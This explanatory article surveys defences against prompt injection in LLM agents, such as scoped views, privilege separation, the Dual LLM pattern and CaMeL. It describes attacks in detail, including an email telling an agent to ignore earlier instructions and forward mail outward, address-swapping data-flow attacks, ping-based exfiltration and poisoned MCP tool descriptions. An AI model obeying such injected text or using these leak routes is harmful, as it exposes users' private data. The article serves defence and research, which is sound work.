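# Restricting what each model sees in LLM agents: information-flow scoping and privilege separation against prompt injection

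## Why does it matter what a language model agent can see?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling software tools, such as functions that read a mailbox, search the web or transfer money. Most agents combine the developer's instructions, the user's request, private documents and tool results, including material that strangers wrote, into a single text for the model. An attacker who can place a sentence in that text can sometimes redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection.

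Information-flow scoping and privilege separation limit the damage an injected instruction can do to an agent. Information-flow scoping gives each model or tool a limited view of the conversation. Privilege separation withholds the power to act from any component that reads untrusted text, which is text an attacker could have written or altered. Both ideas are older than language models, but here they address the way an ordinary agent assembles its text.

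### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The controller, which is ordinary software around the model, assembles a list of messages and a description of the available tools, and sends both to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. The controller runs the requested tool, appends the result to the list and queries the model again. The model executes nothing itself, and the controller can refuse a call.

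Every message has a role. In the common scheme, a system message holds the developer's instructions, a user message holds the task, assistant messages hold the model's outputs, and tool messages hold the results of tool calls. The roles are ranked, and in Codex a system message takes priority over a developer message, which takes priority over a user message. Software turns the whole list of messages into one string before the model processes it.

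The string keeps growing because Codex resends the entire history at each step. Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. Codex replaces the history with a shorter list only when the conversation approaches the model's length limit. An email that the agent fetched at its second step is therefore normally still in the model's input at its tenth.

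The context is all the text a model receives for one response. The shared record is the system's complete log of messages, tool calls and results. In the basic loop the two are nearly the same, but this isn't technically necessary.

### Why role markers do not separate instructions from data

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) writes the basic operation as F(p ∥ d), where the model F receives a prompt p, which states the task, followed by data d. Nothing in the operation prevents d from containing instructions of its own.

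Databases have a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers guard against this with prepared statements, which set the command before any user data arrives. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that language models have no equivalent because they process trusted and untrusted text as one stream of tokens. Role markers, the nearest substitute, are part of the same stream, and developers train models to give text inside a tool marker less authority than text inside a user marker.

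One measure of how well such training works is the instruction-data separation score, described in *ASIDE* (2025). Researchers insert an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores high if it executes the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reported scores between 13.3% and 73.2%, so even the best model executed more than a quarter of the instructions that it should have treated as data. Those models are old now, and the test used system and user messages as a rough proxy for instructions and data.

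More recently, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests that the markers are weak because how a text sounds affects the role a model perceives far more than its label does. The researchers trained classifiers to detect a text's role from a model's internal activations. The training texts were identical apart from the markers around them, so the classifiers could learn only what the markers contribute. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's reasoning. With correct markers, the classifiers identified the reasoning passages as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers.

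This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In a related test, Ye and colleagues reworded attack texts to keep the argument but drop the style of the model's own reasoning. Success fell from 61% to 10%, which is decent evidence that the style helps cause the attacks to succeed. The six models they attacked were all OpenAI releases from 2025. Plainly worded injections mostly failed, succeeding 0–2% of the time against five of the models and 26% against the other. Models' resistance to injection therefore seems to depend partly on cues that an attacker can imitate.

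### The Project X attack

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with an example. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails on the progress of Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

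Suppose the agent has a tool for reading mail and a tool for sending it, and no defence beyond role markers. Its context begins with the system message, the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model responds with a call to fetch emails about Project X. The controller fetches them and appends their text, including the attacker's line, as a tool message. It then sends the whole list of messages back to the model.

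The same string now contains two instructions about sending email, one from the user and one from the attacker. The model's next output could be a call that sends a summary to the manager, as the user asked, or one that sends a private email to a stranger, as the attacker asked. Both calls have the same form and the agent has permission for both, so the controller executes whichever one the model outputs. If the model follows the attacker, it may still write the summary afterwards, so the user gets a normal reply and has no reason to suspect anything. The attacker needed only the user's email address and didn't break into any account.

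In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in content that the agent reads. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies text meant to override the developer's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the indirect form and demonstrated it on real systems, including Bing Chat. Attackers have since used it outside research. In October 2026 the security firm Barracuda described phishing emails with hidden text for the AI assistants that summarise people's inboxes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The firm did not say how widespread the campaign was.

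Security researchers have long called a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler on a commercial timesharing system that had permission to write in its own directory because it kept a statistics file there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. The user wasn't authorized to write to the billing file, but the compiler was, and the operating system checked only the compiler's authority.

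The Project X agent is such a deputy. It uses the user's authority to send mail because of a sentence written by someone without that authority. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) applied Hardy's term to language models early on, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the phrase "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a token that both identified a file and carried the right to write to it, so that the user's file and the compiler's file always had separate permissions. This remedy is harder to apply to an agent, because the confusion arises while the model is reading its context, before it makes any request for a file or a message.

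### Injection, leaks and misuse

Agent security is better treated as three separate problems, even though the Project X attack combines an injected instruction with a leak.

The first is the third party's instruction. Besides theft, an injection can also delete files, run up costs or change the payment details on an invoice. An email that falsely says Project X is on schedule doesn't meet the definition, because it corrupts the summary but leaves the task as the user set it. Jacob and colleagues place such false inputs outside their threat model.

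Private data can also reach the wrong reader. When an attacker causes this, it is usually called data exfiltration. Email is only one of many routes. Willison lists web requests, links that carry the data in their address and leak it when the user clicks, and images, which leak it as soon as they are displayed. Some routes are easy to overlook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not for the network utility "ping". An injected instruction could use ping to send out secrets inside the name of the server it looked up. Data can also leak without an attacker, because, as Costa and colleagues note, models make mistakes even when all their data is trustworthy. An agent could leak a confidential salary figure by mistakenly copying it into the Project X summary.

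The remaining problem is a harmful request from the user, such as a request to write a fraudulent email. The instruction comes from the person the agent is supposed to obey, so nobody has hijacked the agent. Any protection comes from the model's training to refuse.

A defence against one of these problems may not prevent the others. If the model that acts never sees the email text, the attacker's line can't influence it, but the agent will still send a summary to the wrong manager if the user misspells a name. It will also send the fraudulent email if the user asks for it, since Costa and colleagues, like most designers of such defences, assume that the user is trustworthy. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may prevent the fraudulent email but miss the attacker's instruction. Sending an email to an outside address is not harmful in itself, and in the Project X case it is harmful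 only because of who asked for it.

### Two ideas from older computer security

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) presents privilege separation for OpenSSH, a program that lets people log in to remote computers. OpenSSH needs the highest system privilege for a few operations, such as checking passwords, but it must also parse data from anyone who connects. In the original design, one process did both, so a single bug in the parsing code could let an attacker take control of the machine.

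They split it into two processes. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. A privileged process, the monitor, never touches that traffic and performs sensitive operations on request. The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, which changes with the stage of the login, and it shuts down if it receives an invalid one. The requests are also narrow. For example, the unprivileged process can ask for a digital signature but not for the signing key. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process therefore gains only the little access that process had.

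After OpenSSH was split into privileged and unprivileged processes, about two thirds of its code, including libraries, ran without privilege. Provos and colleagues found that the separation would have contained past security holes in OpenSSH, including one in an outside compression library that no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found. Login time rose from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds. The weak point is the interface between the two processes, which they warned needs careful auditing.

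In an agent, the component that reads emails is the exposed one, so by the same logic it should not hold the tool that sends them. Several designs therefore use two models. The comparison is imperfect because the exposed process in OpenSSH sends requests in a rigid format that the monitor can check exactly. A model that has read an attacker's email produces prose, which can carry the attacker's instruction to the component that holds the tool.

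The other borrowed idea is information-flow control. A permission system controls whether a component may obtain a piece of data, but not what happens to the data afterwards. Information-flow control labels data with where it came from and who may receive it. Anything derived from the data inherits those labels, and the system checks them before an action takes effect. In the Project X case, the attacker's email would carry an untrusted label, and so would every output from a context that contained it. The controller could then refuse to send a private email outside the company, whatever led the model to request it.

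This scheme is hard to apply to language models. In an ordinary program, one can often trace which inputs affected which outputs. A model's output can depend on anything in its context, so one untrusted email taints everything the model produces afterward. A strict rule would block the legitimate summary as well as the theft, because the summary also draws on the attacker's email. Much of the research is about designing label rules that avoid this.

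### Measuring attacks and usefulness

Researchers report an agent's attack success rate together with its utility, because an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes.

Many published results use AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that simulates four workplaces in which an agent calls tools that read and change stored data. Each workplace has a set of user tasks (such as paying a bill or counting today's appointments) and a set of injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals (such as sending money to a given account or forwarding a security code). The environment plants the attacker's text where a stranger could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. The security test cases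 pair every user task with every injection task from the same workplace.

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Short programs inspect the stored data and the agent's output to check what happened, such as whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues chose these programs over a language model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

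Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task and the attack has no side effects. An agent that mailed the Project X summary but also leaked the private email would fail on utility under attack, and the attack would count as successful.

The attack success rate can understate how vulnerable an agent is. It applies only to the attack wording the researchers tried. When they let the attacker pick the best of four wordings for each case, success against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rose by about ten percentage points. A weak model can also look safe because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. And an attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's whole goal. One travel task called for booking an expensive hotel and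 emailing out the user's personal details, and the agent often did one of the two but never both.

The 2024 scores are out of date, but researchers still use the environment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 task combinations in it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on its four suites. The environment covers injected instructions and the leaks they cause. Its user tasks are legitimate, so a good score doesn't show how a model handles harmful requests from users.

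Debenedetti and colleagues tried a crude form of separation as one of their first defences. Before reading any untrusted data, the model chose which tools the task would need, and the controller withheld the rest. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only read data, while the attacker's goal requires changing or sending something. The defence cannot help when the user's task and the attacker's need the same tools, as they did in 17% of cases. The Project X request has the same problem, because the agent cannot send the manager a summary without the tool that the attacker wants to use.

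## How can one conversation be shown differently to different models and tools?

When withholding tools doesn't work, as with Project X, the controller can withhold text instead. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the controller chooses which messages to send it in each call, and can send a different selection to another model or to a tool.

### Defining a view

The shared record is a list of messages. An actor is anything that may receive part of the list, such as the user, a model, a tool or a log. For each message m and actor a, a function V(m, a) returns the full message, a placeholder that marks the message without giving its content, or nothing. The actor's view is the sequence of these results. A model's context is its view plus whatever belongs to that model alone, such as its instructions and tool descriptions.

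Suppose two records differ only in one message, which is the attacker's email in the first and a harmless email in the second. If V returns nothing for that message when the actor is the model that plans the task, that model's view is identical in both cases. Its possible outputs then have the same probabilities, so the attacker's words can't have affected them. This guarantee holds however gullible the model is, but it fails if the model sees anything derived from the hidden message, such as a summary.

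Telling the model to ignore the email gives no such guarantee. The email stays in the context, so the model still processes it when computing its next output, and only training determines whether the instruction works. The instruction is another label, and Ye and colleagues found that labels matter less than style. Nor does the instruction protect secrets, because the model can still copy them by mistake.

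Removing a message doesn't undo the effects it has already had. If the model reads an email containing an attacker's instruction and then writes a plan, the plan may still reflect that instruction after the email is removed. Separate views are also somewhat less efficient, because the provider can't reuse its earlier computation once the controller removes or replaces an early message.

### Four permissions

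Four permissions are worth separating for each actor: reading messages, writing messages into the record, having its text treated as instruction, and acting, which means calling tools that change something outside the conversation. The basic agent loop doesn't separate them. Any text that someone gets into the record also enters the context, and the model that reads it can act on it.

The controller can directly enforce three of the permissions because it builds the view, appends each new message and executes each tool call, and it can refuse at any of those points. It cannot directly control which text the model treats as an instruction. A message format can specify an intended order of priority, but the model has to apply it. For example, the harmony format, which OpenAI designed for its gpt-oss models, ranks the model's own messages below the user's and tool results last.

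A designer who doesn't trust the model to apply the ranking can use information-flow scoping or privilege separation instead. For Project X, both mean that one model reads the mail and another decides what to send.

### From a common thread to separate contexts

Some systems with several agents show them all the same conversation history. *MARCO* (Shrimal, Kanagaraj and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built at Amazon for restaurant and retail businesses. A base agent hands the conversation to a specialist, such as one that investigates falling sales, and that specialist can hand it to another. At each handover, the controller replaces the system message with the new specialist's instructions and adds a note that a switch occurred. It leaves the rest of the history unchanged because information one agent received from the user or a tool might be useful to the next.

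In MARCO, V returns the full message for every task agent, and only the instructions and tools differ. The sales specialist can look up slow-selling items but cannot change a menu price. This is weak protection against injection. If a customer review contained an instruction to cut all prices, the sales specialist would have no tool to do it, but the review would still be in the thread when an agent with the pricing tool took over. MARCO gives tool results their own role marker, and Shrimal and colleagues claim that this prevents malicious users from overriding the system's instructions, but it still depends on the model respecting the marker.

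*AI Multi-Agent Interoperability Extension for Managing Multiparty Conversations* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2024) proposes rules for conversations among assistants from different makers. A component called the Floor Manager routes the messages, and an agent called the Convener decides who may speak and who may join. By default, everyone present receives every utterance, even one addressed to a single participant.

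They therefore add a "private" setting. The Floor Manager delivers a private utterance only to its named recipients and tells everyone else only that an utterance occurred. In their example, a user orders flowers and the florist's assistant needs payment. The Convener brings in a payment agent, which privately asks the user for a one-time security code. The payment agent then tells the florist's assistant only that the payment succeeded.

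The proposal also separates reading from writing. A participant muted by the Convener still receives messages, but the Floor Manager stops delivering its utterances to the other participants. The Floor Manager still forwards all messages to the Convener, including those from muted participants. Private utterances may therefore be hidden only from the other participants, which would make the Convener a valuable target. Gosmar and colleagues leave implementation to whoever builds the system, so their rules specify who should receive a message but don't show that any software complies.

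Enforcement is more concrete in *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), where several worker models edit one structured document instead of chatting with each other. At the start, a model called the Architect reads the user's request and writes a contract for each worker, listing which parts of the document that worker may read and which it may change. For example, a worker that gathers evidence can read the question and the unresolved claims and can add evidence, but it can't mark a claim as verified.

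Ordinary software, called the kernel, enforces the contracts. Before each call, it assembles the worker's view from the permitted parts of the document, up to a size limit. It replaces large collections with short summaries and handles, which are fixed names the worker can use to request the full items later. When the worker proposes a change, the kernel tries it on a temporary copy. It accepts the change only if the format is correct, the worker has permission to edit that part of the document, the edit can be applied, and the result satisfies the document's rules. The kernel also logs a fingerprint of the view behind each proposal, so an investigator can trace a bad edit to the text the worker had seen.

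The Architect runs once, before any worker, so text that the workers fetch later can't change who may read what. This helps against injection, but the Architect is itself a language model and may grant too much access. The kernel checks that each path in a contract exists, but a path can exist without the worker needing it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an overly permissive design weakens the separation between roles.

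They tested the kernel with 200 faulty updates of each of several kinds. None of the unauthorized writes got through, compared with 68% in a plain shared memory and 52% in a structured one. False claims in the correct format still got through 43% of the time. These results concern permission to write, and they don't measure resistance to an attacker's email because the tests used bad updates rather than injected instructions. Restricted views did make the workers more useful. On a set of simulated household tasks, removing these views caused one of the two largest drops in success of any component tested, and the smallest view size gave the best balance of success and cost.

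Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era*, go further from the common thread. In their research system, SCION, no agent receives the whole state of the system, and the controller assembles a context for each agent when it runs. They write the context of agent a at time t as

C = I ∪ O ∪ E ∪ T ∪ S ∪ M

where I is the agent's identity and mission, O the current objective and constraints, E the state of its workspace, T its tools, S its skills and M the memory retrieved for it. In MARCO a message reaches an agent by default, while in SCION it arrives only if the controller selects it. The second default is safer because a forgotten rule leaves an agent with too little information, and someone is likely to notice that. An agent with too much information may work perfectly well until an attack.

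All SCION agents run on the same software, and a profile determines what each one may "see, invoke, remember, and write". That list covers three of the four permissions, but not the one that determines whose text counts as an instruction. SCION is mainly designed to keep a long project's central conversation free of failed attempts and tool output. It also has some security value because agents shared across projects don't receive any project's private files or credentials.

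Showing a model less text does not necessarily make its work worse, though the evidence is mixed. In *AstronOS*, Nie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a model on five planning tasks, each run over three fresh sessions. The model passed 14 of 15 runs when their software prepared a specific input for each session, and 2 of 15 when it received the full history. But it passed none when given a rolling summary or a compact structured record, which were also selective. The best-performing condition also used different software to run the task, so the result supports their system as a whole rather than short contexts in general.

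### Audience and recipient fields

Message formats often have a field for the intended reader, which a developer could easily mistake for access control. Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools, has an "audience" field that can name the user, the assistant or both. The specification, including the 25 November release (Model Context Protocol, 2025), classes this field as an optional hint that applications can use to filter content. If a mail server marked an email as intended only for the user, an application could still give it to the model without violating the specification.

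The same specification does allow real access control elsewhere. A server can limit its list of documents to those the caller's credentials permit, which hides the others from the application. But the credentials come with the application's request, so if the application uses the same ones for every model it runs, the server has no basis for treating the models differently. The application must then separate the models itself.

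MCP Apps, an extension that puts small interactive interfaces inside a chat, also has a visibility setting for tools. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a tool can be visible to the model, the interface or both, and the default is both. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* recommends the interface-only setting for actions such as updating a shopping cart, which the model doesn't need to call. The host application has to hide these tools from the model. According to the instructions for AI SDK, a toolkit for building such applications, developers should sort the tools by visibility and pass only the model-visible ones to the model.

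Tool results are less predictable because hosts differ in what they show the model. The Model Context Protocol documentation warns that some hosts include more of a result than the specification requires. It also says a host may keep a field called structuredContent out of the model's context. OpenAI, however, tells developers of ChatGPT apps that the model reads structuredContent word for word and that a separate metadata field goes only to the interface. A developer who puts a customer's address in structuredContent could therefore hide it from the model on one host and expose it on another.

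Harmony's recipient field determines which tool runs, but it doesn't hide anything from the model. When a gpt-oss model calls a weather function, the message header names that function, and the controller uses the name to decide what to run. The function's result comes back in a message addressed to the assistant. Both messages then become part of the model's next input, together with the rest of the conversation.

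Harmony also divides the model's output into channels, one of which holds its reasoning. OpenAI advises developers not to show this channel to users, because it doesn't meet the safety standards of the final answer. It also advises them to drop old reasoning from later inputs once the model has given its final answer, but to keep it while the model is still calling tools. The developer's software has to follow both rules, and OpenAI's own library doesn't always drop old reasoning when it should. According to *harmony utils*, part of the model-running program vLLM, the library drops it when the very last assistant message is a final answer, but misses some longer conversations in which the user's application sends back reasoning from earlier turns. vLLM therefore removes this reasoning separately.

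### Project X in five messages

For the Project X request, suppose the planner is a privileged model, which chooses actions and may call consequential tools. The mail reader is a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no such tools. The table gives one reasonable set of views.

| Message | User | Planner | Mail reader | Mail-sending tool | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user's request | Full | Full | Nothing | Nothing | Full |
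| 2. The planner's order to summarise the Project X emails | Nothing | Full | Full | Nothing | Full |
| 3. The emails, including the attacker's | Placeholder | Placeholder | Full | Nothing | Full |
| 4. The mail reader's summary | Full | Placeholder | Full | Full | Full |
| 5. The planner's order to send the summary to the manager | Full | Full | Nothing | Full | Full |

The planner never receives the text of the emails or the summary. It refers to the summary through an opaque variable, a name for a stored value it can't read. It instructs the controller to send that value to the manager, and the controller inserts the text when it calls the mail-sending tool. The attacker's line can't make the planner choose a different recipient because the planner never reads it.

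The mail reader does receive the line and may obey it. It has no tool for sending mail and never sees the fifth message, so the most it can do is write a bad summary. This could still do harm, because the manager might receive a false report, or a private detail from another email that the attacker asked the reader to include. These views protect the choice of action and recipient, but not the content of what the agent sends.

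Under MARCO's rule, the planner and the mail reader would both have "Full" in every row, so the planner would read the attacker's instruction in the third row. If all five messages were private utterances under the rules of Gosmar and colleagues, every "Nothing" would become a placeholder, because excluded participants still learn that someone spoke. This would make little difference for the mail-sending tool, but it could matter between two companies' agents if the existence of a conversation were confidential.

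### How hidden content gets out

The planner is protected only if nothing it sees depends on the content of the emails, and summaries can easily break this condition. In SCION, specialist agents work in their own sessions and return condensed findings to the coordinator, the agent that delegates further work. If the mail reader reported to the planner in this way, the attacker's instruction could survive in the summary and reach the planner as another agent's finding. Gosmar and colleagues let the Convener give a new participant a summary of the conversation so far, which could reveal private utterances that the Convener had received. It is safer to write each summary only from messages that its reader was allowed to receive in full.

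With shared memory, a message hidden from an agent can still affect it long after the conversation ends. SCION condenses older dialogue, saves facts that seem stable to long-term memory, and later retrieves them for other agents. Suppose the mail reader stored the sentence "Project X updates also go to this outside address". A planner that never received the email could retrieve it weeks later, and unless the memory recorded the sentence's source, the planner could not tell that a stranger wrote it. SCION restricts which agents can read and write each kind of memory. Those restrictions would have to follow the same boundary as the agents' views of the conversation, or the planner could get from memory what the controller had kept out of its messages.

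Error messages can expose text that should be hidden from a model, too. PatchBoard includes recent rejection feedback in a worker's view, about the worker itself or the part of the document it is working on. If that feedback quoted another worker's rejected edit, it could disclose something outside the receiving worker's contract. Errors can also reveal that an item exists. MCP requires servers to return an error for a missing document and forbids an empty result, which would leave it unclear whether the document existed. This helps in ordinary use, but if a server returned different errors for missing and forbidden documents, an agent could guess names to find out which confidential files exist.

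The log contains everything that the views hide because an investigator needs the complete record. Zhang and colleagues recommend access controls, retention limits, and redaction. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coordinates teams of coding agents and keeps audit records separate from the agents' contexts. Saved conversations need similar care because software reloads them. The gap that vLLM documents arises when an application returns old reasoning along with the history. In the Project X case, an application that restored a saved session without applying V again would expose the emails to the planner.

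Even a placeholder reveals some information. A controller might name each placeholder after the email's subject line to help the planner tell them apart. A subject such as "Redundancies in March" would then disclose a secret, and an attacker could get an instruction to the planner by putting it in the subject line. Neutral names such as "email_3" avoid both problems, but they still reveal how many emails matched the search, which anyone can increase by sending more.

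## How can the model that acts be kept from reading untrusted text?

The Project X planner above could send an email without reading any emails. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between a privileged model and a quarantined model. Later designs mostly keep this division and add protection for the values that the permitted actions use.

### The Dual LLM pattern, step by step

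For Project X, the pattern works like this:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model orders a search for recent emails on Project X and tells the controller to store the result as VAR1.
3. The controller runs the search and stores the emails, including the attacker's. The privileged model learns only that the search has finished.
4. The privileged model orders a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model.
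5. The controller replaces the name VAR1 with the text of the emails, sends the prompt to the quarantined model and stores the reply as VAR2. It tells the privileged model that the summary is ready.
6. The privileged model orders an email to the manager with VAR2 as its body. The controller inserts the summary and sends the message.

Willison assumes that an attacker could take control of the quarantined model at any moment. Even with full control of it, the attacker can't choose a different tool, add a second email or change the recipient, provided the manager's address comes from somewhere the attacker can't write to, such as the company directory.

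Willison lets the privileged model read the quarantined model's output only if ordinary software can verify it, for example when it is a choice from a fixed list of categories. Passing a summary through another model wouldn't make it safe for the privileged model to read, because an injection can survive in that model's reply.

Data may also leak when the controller shows a stored value to the user. Willison says a model exposed to both untrusted text and private data should not output external links or images, except to addresses the developer has approved in advance. Plain text can still leak data. An injected instruction could make the quarantined model encode private emails as a string of seemingly meaningless characters and promise the user a funny picture for pasting it into a certain website. Willison generally distrusts AI filters for injection, but he thinks a model that warns users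 about this trick might help, since a false alarm would do little harm.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that shows untrusted text to the privileged model, such as naming stored emails after their subject lines, can defeat its protection. The pattern also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so text the user copies from a web page goes straight to the privileged model. The usual alternative is to ask the user to approve every action, but he expected this to fail because people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

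### Corrupting a value instead of adding an action

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a further weakness. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it.

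The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, and an attacker who can write in them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The controller then sends the document to the attacker. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this a data-flow attack. The control flow, meaning which actions the agent takes and in what order, is unchanged, because the privileged model's plan already included sending this document to the address in the notes.

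The Project X request is less exposed because the recipient doesn't depend on the emails. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to the project lead named in the emails, the attacker could have supplied the recipient.

Private data can leak even when the recipient is fixed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a small example, with a proof checked by the software Isabelle/HOL. The agent reads the user's private notes, reads an email from the attacker, asks the quarantined model to write a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the attacker. Without an injected instruction, the reply would depend only on the email, but an instruction in the email can make the quarantined model copy the notes into the reply, which the controller then sends as planned.

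Defining a leak takes some care because useful agents often disclose private data on purpose. Noninterference, a classical standard, requires that nothing the attacker receives depend on the user's secrets. This would rule out an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times.

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same checks, but its model never obeys untrusted text. An agent leaks a pair of secrets if two of its runs, one with each secret, receive the same messages from the attacker and yet show the attacker different things. The agent is relatively secure if

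Leaks(agent) ⊆ Leaks(reference),

so that every pair the agent leaks is one the reference agent could also leak, possibly in response to a different message.

Suppose the notes contain "a" in one run and "b" in the other, and the attacker sends the same malicious email in both. The real agent replies with "a" in the first run and "b" in the second. The reference agent's reply depends only on the email, so it's the same in both runs, whichever email the attacker chooses. The real agent therefore fails the test. The meeting assistant passes even if it obeys an injected instruction to send the calendar, because it would have sent the same calendar in response to a genuine meeting request.

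Dongol acknowledges a gap in this standard. Suppose an agent's task is to tell the sender whether a guess at some secret is correct. Given the right guess, the reference agent can distinguish any two secrets, so an agent still counts as secure even if an injection makes it reveal the whole secret at once. Dongol defines a stricter version that rules this out by requiring that the reference agent's messages not depend on the secret.

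In the example with the notes, the quarantined model could copy the notes only because the controller had included them in its prompt. If the plan had given it only the email, it could have written the same legitimate reply without being able to leak the notes. A quarantined model should therefore also see only what its task requires. In Project X, a single query contains all the emails, so the attacker's email can cause the model to use content from the others. The controller could avoid this by requesting a separate summary of each email and joining the summaries itself, though the result would probably read less well.

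### CaMeL: a program written before any email arrives

Google DeepMind's answer to data-flow attacks is CaMeL (2025), short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". As Willison describes it, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of the Python language. For Project X, the program might look like this:

```
manager = look_up_manager()
emails = search_emails("Project X")
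summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarise the progress in these emails", emails)
send_email(recipient=manager, subject="Project X", body=summary)
```

The privileged model writes this program before the agent reads any untrusted data. It sees only the user's request and a description of the tools and the environment. In Willison's original pattern, the privileged model gives instructions one at a time, but here it writes the whole plan at the start.

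A custom interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. In this example, the emails come from a mailbox that strangers can send to, so the interpreter tags them as untrusted. The summary is based on the emails, so it gets the same tag. The manager's address comes from the company directory, so it remains trusted. The tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, can also record who may read each value.

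Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A policy for sending email might require that the recipient's address is trusted and that the recipient is allowed to read everything the message derives from. The Project X program meets the first condition. It would fail the second if the search had also returned an email from the personnel department that the manager isn't allowed to read. In Bob's case, the address derives from the meeting notes, so it may not be genuine. If it isn't already on a list of trusted addresses, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

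The program and the policies give different kinds of protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues say an agent has control-flow integrity if it can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted data can influence which branch the program takes but can't add a new one. CaMeL provides this even without policies, but it needs them to stop the data-flow attack on Bob's document.

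Policies can also block legitimate work. Dongol adds CaMeL-style tags to the example with the private notes. The quarantined model's reply counts as private because one of its inputs was private, and the controller won't send private values to the attacker. This protects the notes however the quarantined model behaves, but it also stops the agent from sending an honest reply. If the quarantined model saw only the email, its reply would carry no private tag, and the controller could send it.

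Branches in the plan can leak information despite the tags. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan sends the attacker the number 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so either message passes the check. An injection can make the answer depend on the private notes, so that the attacker learns one bit about them. Dongol does not model CaMeL's strict mode, which is designed to prevent this by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them.

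The planner is also not completely isolated, because it reads the tool descriptions. Dongol describes an attack in which a malicious MCP server hides an instruction in a tool's description, telling the agent to pass that tool the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. If a privileged model read such a description while planning, the attacker's instruction would reach it before it wrote the program. Plan-first designs therefore need trusted tools as well as a trusted user.

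### Policies and approvals

Willison says CaMeL is the first defence he has seen that claims strong guarantees against prompt injection. He values this because attackers can keep searching for the 1% of attacks that a 99% effective filter misses. Splitting the work between two models could also help privacy. The privileged model needs to be good at planning and programming, but a smaller model may be enough to extract an address or summarise an email. A user could run the smaller model on their own device, so the company that provides the larger one would never see the emails.

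His main concern is that someone has to write and maintain the policies. He has worked in application security for two decades and still finds such rules hard to get right. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and warns that users who receive too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything.

An approval that is too broad can let an attack succeed even when the user is careful. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent that isn't split into two models reads emails and sends replies that the user has approved. Each approval permits one message, whatever it contains. After the user approves a reply, but before the agent sends it, the model follows instructions in an attacker's email and sends out private data. This uses up the approval, so the controller then blocks the reply the user wanted to send.

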